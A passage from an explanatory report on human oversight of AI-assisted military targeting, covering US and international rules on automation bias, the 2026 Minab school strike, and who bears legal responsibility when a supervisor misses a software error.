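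Reports in 2026 conflicted on whether the directive still required human judgment. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement. But Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described it in July as existing policy, and Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in June that the Pentagon had last updated the directive in 2023. The text was therefore probably still in force in the summer of 2026, but the January memo puts rapid adoption first, which could affect how strictly officials apply the directive.

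*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to the congressional armed services committees, objects that the directive leaves its key phrase undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. The bill that Axios describes would put human oversight into federal law. That would make the requirement harder to withdraw but no easier to check, unless the law also defined adequate oversight.

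The directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems, which leaves a larger gap for the kind of review that failed at Minab. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a House defense bill would order a revision to cover mission planning. Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the magazine that the military's use of such software in the war with Iran showed the need for "some kind of governance around those too".

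The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) is broader, covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". However, the declaration is not legally binding, and a state could comply by giving these people a lecture. In Skitka's experiment, about the best result of such teaching was a drop in the number of wrong instructions followed, from 3.84 to 2.59.

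The third text is a May 2025 draft from a group of government experts who discuss autonomous weapons under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The draft, which Kahn and colleagues quote, would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The word "detect" brings it closest of the three to requiring measurement, since a military can't reliably detect automation bias without knowing how often its people accept wrong advice. But the words "or" and "as much as possible" would make such a requirement easy to avoid.

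| | What it covers | Does a person have to be present? | Does the person need training? | Does anyone measure whether they catch faults? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Requires human judgment, not constant watching | Yes | No required hit rate, though weapons need testing |
| Political Declaration | Military AI in general | Assumes that people use or approve it | Yes | No |
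| UN provision on automation bias, May 2025 draft | Autonomous weapons | Does not settle this | Leaves the measures open | Possibly, through "detect" |

In September 2026, Bonnie Docherty told the UN experts that their draft's prohibitions and regulations, with their emphasis on the human role, provided a valuable framework (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). In November 2026, governments decided to start developing international rules. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

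Such rules could require measured results. Governments would probably agree more easily on how to run a test than on a pass mark, since they are unlikely to reveal how often their own supervisors fail.

### The September 2026 hearing

The same question reached Congress on 16 September 2026, when a House human rights body held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses:

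- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston

According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The experiments support this, since a supervisor can approve a recommendation without being able to tell whether it is wrong.

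Brown's organization had already proposed a stronger remedy. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until adequate rules are in place. This would avoid depending on supervisors to catch the software's mistakes, but it would not have corrected the old record that put the Minab school on a target list. Militaries would also object that it makes them give up systems that may find real threats sooner. A moratorium worded this way could still allow software that searches for reasons not to attack, such as a school on a public map.

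### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that policies requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies, mainly on civilian uses of algorithms. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. Yet an agency can still answer objections by pointing to the person in charge. Officials can be falsely reassured by this, and may adopt a system they would otherwise have refused.

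Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm a target that software has already found and classified. According to the article, the operator's click "may reassure the public" but "may also become a ritual".

Green's first step is too general for targeting. People caught 78% of falsified drone positions after a warning, and the West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice when they could see the aircraft, but people did badly when they had nothing to check the advice against. A rule that only requires a person to approve each attack does not distinguish between these situations, so Green's second step applies to it even if supervisors are sometimes very good at catching faults.

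Rules could set a measurable standard that supervisors must meet. For example, a unit might have to catch at least 87 of 100 planted errors, at its normal workload and within the time available before an attack, without exceeding a set false-alarm rate. If catches are independent, a unit that catches 80% of such errors on average would reach 87 about 5% of the time, while one that averages 90% would reach it about 88% of the time. A unit that failed would have to handle fewer recommendations, retrain or stop using the system. These numbers are illustrative, and the right pass mark would depend on the harm a missed fault could do.

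This reply is close to Green's own proposal, which would require agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit their case for public review. The evidence requirement would suit a military quite well. Public review is harder, because an enemy could learn from a published hit rate which false targets are likely to get through. Independent inspectors with access to the results could do some of the reviewing instead, if they had the power to stop a failing unit from using the system.

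Even then, the test would cover only the faults its designers had thought to plant. It would also need people to run it, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff before the war with Iran. Commanders under pressure might schedule tests for quiet weeks or excuse a unit they needed. These are good reasons to design the tests carefully, but a rule that requires only a signature is more vulnerable to such problems, because a unit can comply without catching any faults.

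## Who is responsible when the supervisor misses a fault?

When an attack hits the wrong target, the officer who approved it is usually the easiest person to identify. Legal responsibility may also fall on the commander who set up the review, the state whose forces fired and, in rare cases, the company that built the software. It depends largely on what each of them knew, could have found out and had time to do.

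### Duties before and during an attack

The main duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it. However, *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab school strike, explains that lawyers widely regard the relevant provisions as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

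Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. What is feasible depends on the time, information and resources available, so an officer with a week to examine a building must do more than a crew with a missile 18 seconds from impact. If doubt remains about a place that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, attackers must presume it is civilian. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify covers the entire targeting process, including stages that use decision-support systems. On that view, a commander can't satisfy the duty by saying the software had already classified the building.

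Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This duty only helps while someone can still stop the weapon. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target in Minab between the first missile and the other two. Suppose the missiles flew 200 kilometers (an invented distance) at 240 meters a second (an assumed speed). Each flight would take about 14 minutes, so if all three missiles arrived within a few minutes, the last two were already in the air when the first one hit. The duty to cancel would then have applied to anyone who learned of the error and could still redirect them.

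Breaking these duties is not automatically a crime. The United States treats an attack as lawful if it rested on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. A sincere but careless belief does not make the attack lawful, though it may reduce the guilt of the person who held it.

### From honest error to war crime

In the earlier hypothetical, a decision-support system labels a warehouse a weapons store, although an aid group now rents it. An officer approves the strike, which kills six aid workers. The officer's legal position depends on their state of mind.

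| State of mind | What the officer did | Likely consequences for the officer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error | Checked a recent image and a second source, both of them misleading | None, or more training |
| Negligence | Had time to check the date of the report but never did | A reprimand, or prosecution for dereliction of duty |
| Recklessness | Recognized a serious risk that the building was civilian and approved anyway | Prosecution for dereliction, and possibly for a war crime |
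| Intent | Knew that only aid workers used the building | Prosecution for a war crime |

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security concludes that even gross negligence does not meet that standard. But Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement on the Minab findings, counts serious violations that people commit "deliberately or recklessly" as war crimes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness in its 2003 Galić judgment on attacks against civilians in Sarajevo. An officer who knowingly took a serious risk could therefore be guilty under one body of law and not under another.

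US military law gives prosecutors an easier charge to prove, dereliction of duty. They must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a civilian building. However, Just Security notes that the offense covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who left a record out of date.

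### Commanders and states

A commander who personally approves an attack is responsible for that decision. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, under which commanders can be guilty because they failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be held responsible for violations they knew or "should have known" about. Just Security writes that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the treaty applies that higher bar to civilian superiors.

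Even the lower standard does little to help a prosecutor if no subordinate committed a crime. An officer who approves the warehouse strike through an honest or negligent mistake has not committed a war crime, so the commander had no subordinate's crime to prevent. Prosecutors could still look at the commander's own conduct, such as a decision to give reviewers too little time.

The state's responsibility is broader because it covers everything its armed forces do and does not require proof of criminal intent. According to Human Rights Watch, a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate and prosecute where appropriate. Just Security says a credible allegation is enough to trigger the duty to investigate.

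A state can still argue that its forces did everything feasible and that no violation occurred. It can also compensate victims' families without admitting a violation. In a 1996 settlement over Iran Air 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims but did not accept legal liability.

### One warehouse, four changes

Suppose the officer in the warehouse case had 30 minutes, faced no emergency, and had a screen showing that the report was 14 months old. The officer could have asked for a recent photograph, and not doing so looks like negligence. Responsibility would shift if any one of these facts were different.

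Clicking past a warning to verify a source is stronger evidence of recklessness than missing a fault the screen did not flag, but its strength depends on what the officer took the warning to mean. If the warning appears on every old record and only five in 1,000 of those records are wrong, the officer may honestly think the risk is tiny. A commander who approves all 1,000 without verifying them is in a worse position, because the chance that at least one is wrong is more than 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). Criminal liability usually depends on what someone knew about a particular attack, so it is unclear how much this near-certainty about the whole list would count.

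If a software error hides both the warning and the report's age, the officer cannot have ignored the warning, though they may still be negligent if procedure required them to check the date elsewhere. Investigators would turn to whoever accepted the software without testing it, or knew about the error and left the software in service. Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that military planners choose which datasets such a platform uses, and that the platform can flag old data. Bo argues that failing to configure these settings properly would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions.

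An officer who has ten seconds to review a building that an algorithm has selected as a target can do little more than read the label. If the building will still be there tomorrow, the military could feasibly have spent longer on it, and the person who set the limit bears most of the responsibility. The officer bears some too, since someone who knows that ten seconds is too short to verify a target can reject it. If fighters were firing rockets from the building at a nearby town, the short review might be justified and perhaps nobody would have broken the law.

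An adversary might hack the video feed so that the officer sees men loading rockets instead of aid workers. If the picture was convincing and other checks agreed, the officer made an honest error. A commander who knew the link had been hacked and kept using it might be reckless. The hacker may bear the heaviest responsibility, because someone who deceives an enemy into killing aid workers intends their deaths, although proving who did it could be very hard. The state that carried out the strike would still have to investigate, and its responsibility would depend on whether it could feasibly have detected the hack.

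### How lawyers have judged Minab

If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders approved targets despite warnings that the records were out of date, Minab resembles the case of the ignored warning. The early legal analyses were written without that information.

Just Security, writing when only preliminary findings were known, thought the military had probably broken its duty to verify, since the building was a fixed target and public satellite images showed its civilian use. But it saw no sign that anyone in the targeting chain knew the building was a school, and it considered dereliction of duty a more realistic charge than a war crime. It thought command responsibility was unlikely to apply without evidence that commanders had been specifically warned about the misclassification.

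Bo went further in March, arguing that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She said the result in Minab was so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least accepted the risk. Amnesty International called a failure to identify the school a sign of gross negligence.

Bo is right that a court can infer what people knew from what they failed to do. But the visible playground mainly shows that targeting staff should have recognized the risk, which is the test for negligence. Recklessness requires that someone actually recognized it. The ignored warnings are part of the evidence for that, especially if they were repeated, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes. They make the case for recklessness stronger than it was in March. But they concerned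 the age of the records, and nothing public shows that any of them identified this building as a school, which is the specific warning Just Security looked for.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and not collateral damage from the strike on the base. Crust News reports that the mission found the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence", and that the State Department did not consider the report credible.

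The strike was aimed at the building, but that does not establish whether anyone knew it was a school. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is also lower than the one a criminal court would apply. The US government had not answered the mission's requests for information and meetings. The mission could show without internal US records that the building was recognizable as a school, but most of the evidence of what the targeting staff saw and believed is in records that the Pentagon controls.

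No discipline or prosecution over Minab had become public by mid-October 2026. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon's inquiry is what the Army calls a 15-6 investigation, which a commander orders to establish facts and which can recommend further action. It cannot convict anyone. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that more than two dozen senators asked in July for the findings within a week, along with a plan to prevent another such strike, but a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. Crust News reports that Representative Thomas Massie mentioned the school in a September resolution to impeach Hegseth.

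President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". Even if that is true, it rules out only intent, not negligence or recklessness.

The earlier dismissal of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director may discourage the kind of review that would settle the matter. Cohen reports that in 2025 the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The agency did the review without a specific request from Central Command, and its director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat of that episode after Minab.

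### Can an autonomous weapon leave nobody responsible?

The warehouse and Minab cases both involve decision-support systems, so a person approved each strike. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that fighting a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each wrongful death, and that there may be no such person when a weapon is sufficiently autonomous.

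Sparrow considers whether the designers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The designers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they cannot predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices follow from the commander's orders. The machine chose the target, but punishing it makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

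The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the risks they choose to take. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 50 attacks, and a commander sends it over a busy town. The commander didn't choose who would die but did choose to expose the town to that risk, and is responsible for doing so, much as an artillery commander is responsible for firing an inaccurate gun into a street. Sparrow anticipates this comparison and objects that a shell, unlike the weapon, doesn't pick its victim. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should excuse the commander, who knew about the danger in both cases.

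Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that the people who design, authorize and command such weapons can share responsibility for the harm they cause. A designer who hides a known fault is plainly responsible for some of it. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is criminally guilty. This would compensate victims, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person, not only the state, to answer for the death.

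An operator apparently sent the drones that attacked the gas station in Zaporizhzhia to a civilian place, so that attack does not seem to leave a gap in responsibility. A harder case would be one where a commander sends a well-tested weapon to an area with good reason to expect only tanks there, and it attacks an ambulance because of an error nobody could have foreseen. Perhaps no individual deserves blame for that, or for a well-made bomb that fails mechanically and falls on a house. Few people conclude from such bomb failures that all bombs are unethical.

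The gap in responsibility is wider in criminal law than in morality. Command responsibility applies to crimes committed by subordinates, so it does not cover the mistakes of an autonomous weapon, which cannot commit a crime. A careless commander may deserve blame but lack the state of mind required for a war crime.

### Does the nearest human take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned that the wrong person will be blamed than that no one will be. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control over the system becomes a moral crumple zone by taking the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

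A 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, is a good example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which ran the car, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was reportedly watching a video, so she was partly to blame, but she was also doing the kind of long monitoring job that people do badly.

Military cases give the idea less support. The table includes the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Just Security cites as an earlier case of outdated information.

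| Case | Known consequences |
| --- | --- |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A general recommended a letter of censure for the officer who advised the captain on air threats, but the defense secretary rejected it |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor |
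| Uruzgan, 2010 | Four officers, including a brigade and a battalion commander, received reprimands, and two junior officers were also disciplined |
| Kabul, 2021 | The Pentagon punished nobody |

The Patriot case fits best because the larger problem was the system's false missile track. The proposed censure after Iran Air 655 fits less well because the officer could have checked the ship's accurate data.

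After Belgrade, the CIA punished the people behind the target information, not the bomber's crew. After Uruzgan, reprimands went to people ranked well above those watching the video. After Kabul, nobody was disciplined, although multiple people had misread the driver's errands. When US forces kill the wrong people, mild discipline or none therefore seems more common than a single junior scapegoat. But five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, and the military may have disciplined people in other cases without announcing it.

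Elish's warning could become more relevant as decision-support systems spread. An officer who approves 200 recommendations in a shift is named in 200 records, but the engineer who set the confidence threshold and the commander who set the quota may not be named in any.

### What an inquiry needs to know

Without good records, investigators could not tell the four versions of the warehouse strike apart, because the basic record of each would contain the same label, officer and approval.

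| Question | Record that would help answer it |
| --- | --- |
| What did the screen show? | A recording of the screen, with the versions of the software and data in use |
| How long did the officer have? | The times when the recommendation appeared, when the officer opened it and when any deadline expired |
| What did the officer examine? | Every image, source and warning that the officer opened |
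| What did the officer decide? | Each click, including rejections, and any reason given |
| What did other people know? | Messages, radio calls and earlier objections |
| Was the input genuine? | Original sensor data, stored on a separate system |

The Vincennes inquiry used the ship's tapes to correct the crew's memory of the Airbus's altitude, but the tapes could not show which readouts each person had looked at. Similarly, a screen recording can show that a warning stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, but not whether anyone read it.

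Investigators also need records of ordinary decisions. If an officer dismissed the same warning 400 times that week and the officer's superiors never objected, the problem is probably the unit's routine rather than one person's lapse.

Bo points out that the reasoning of machine learning software can be hard to explain or trace, which could hamper an inquiry. Saving the exact version that produced the recommendation would at least let investigators run it again with the same data. Bo also mentions audit trails that use blockchain, which links records so that later changes are easy to detect. This would stop someone from secretly rewriting the log after a strike, but it would not detect a hacked feed, because the log would store false video just as it arrived.

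Storage is a minor obstacle. At an assumed 10 megabytes a minute, recordings of 1,000 two-minute reviews would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Access is more likely to be a problem. After Minab, Central Command restricted the interview records to a handful of officers, so a unit under investigation should probably not be the only holder of its logs.

### Where the contractor's liability ends

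A company that builds targeting software is unlikely to face the International Criminal Court, which tries only individuals. An employee would generally have to know that their work was going to help someone commit a crime, so a programmer's careless mistake would not be enough.

Civil lawsuits in the United States face two main barriers. The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not open the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

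In the version of the warehouse strike with the missing warning, the company's defense depends on why the warning was missing and what the company knew. If the military asked the company to remove age warnings because officers found them annoying, the company would have a good defense. If the specifications required the warning and a faulty update removed it, the defense should fail because the equipment did not meet the specifications. It should also fail if the company knew that warnings sometimes disappeared and did not tell the military.

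The other barrier is that the harm happened in combat. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, reasoning that the law imposes no duty of reasonable care toward people the military uses force against in combat, even when it hits them by mistake. The aid workers' families might therefore lose even if they could prove that a faulty update had hidden the warning.

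The government is in a better position than the victims because it can enforce its contract with the company. It can demand repairs, withhold payment, or sue for fraud if the company lied about its tests. To do so, it would need a contract that specifies which warnings must appear and who must keep the logs.
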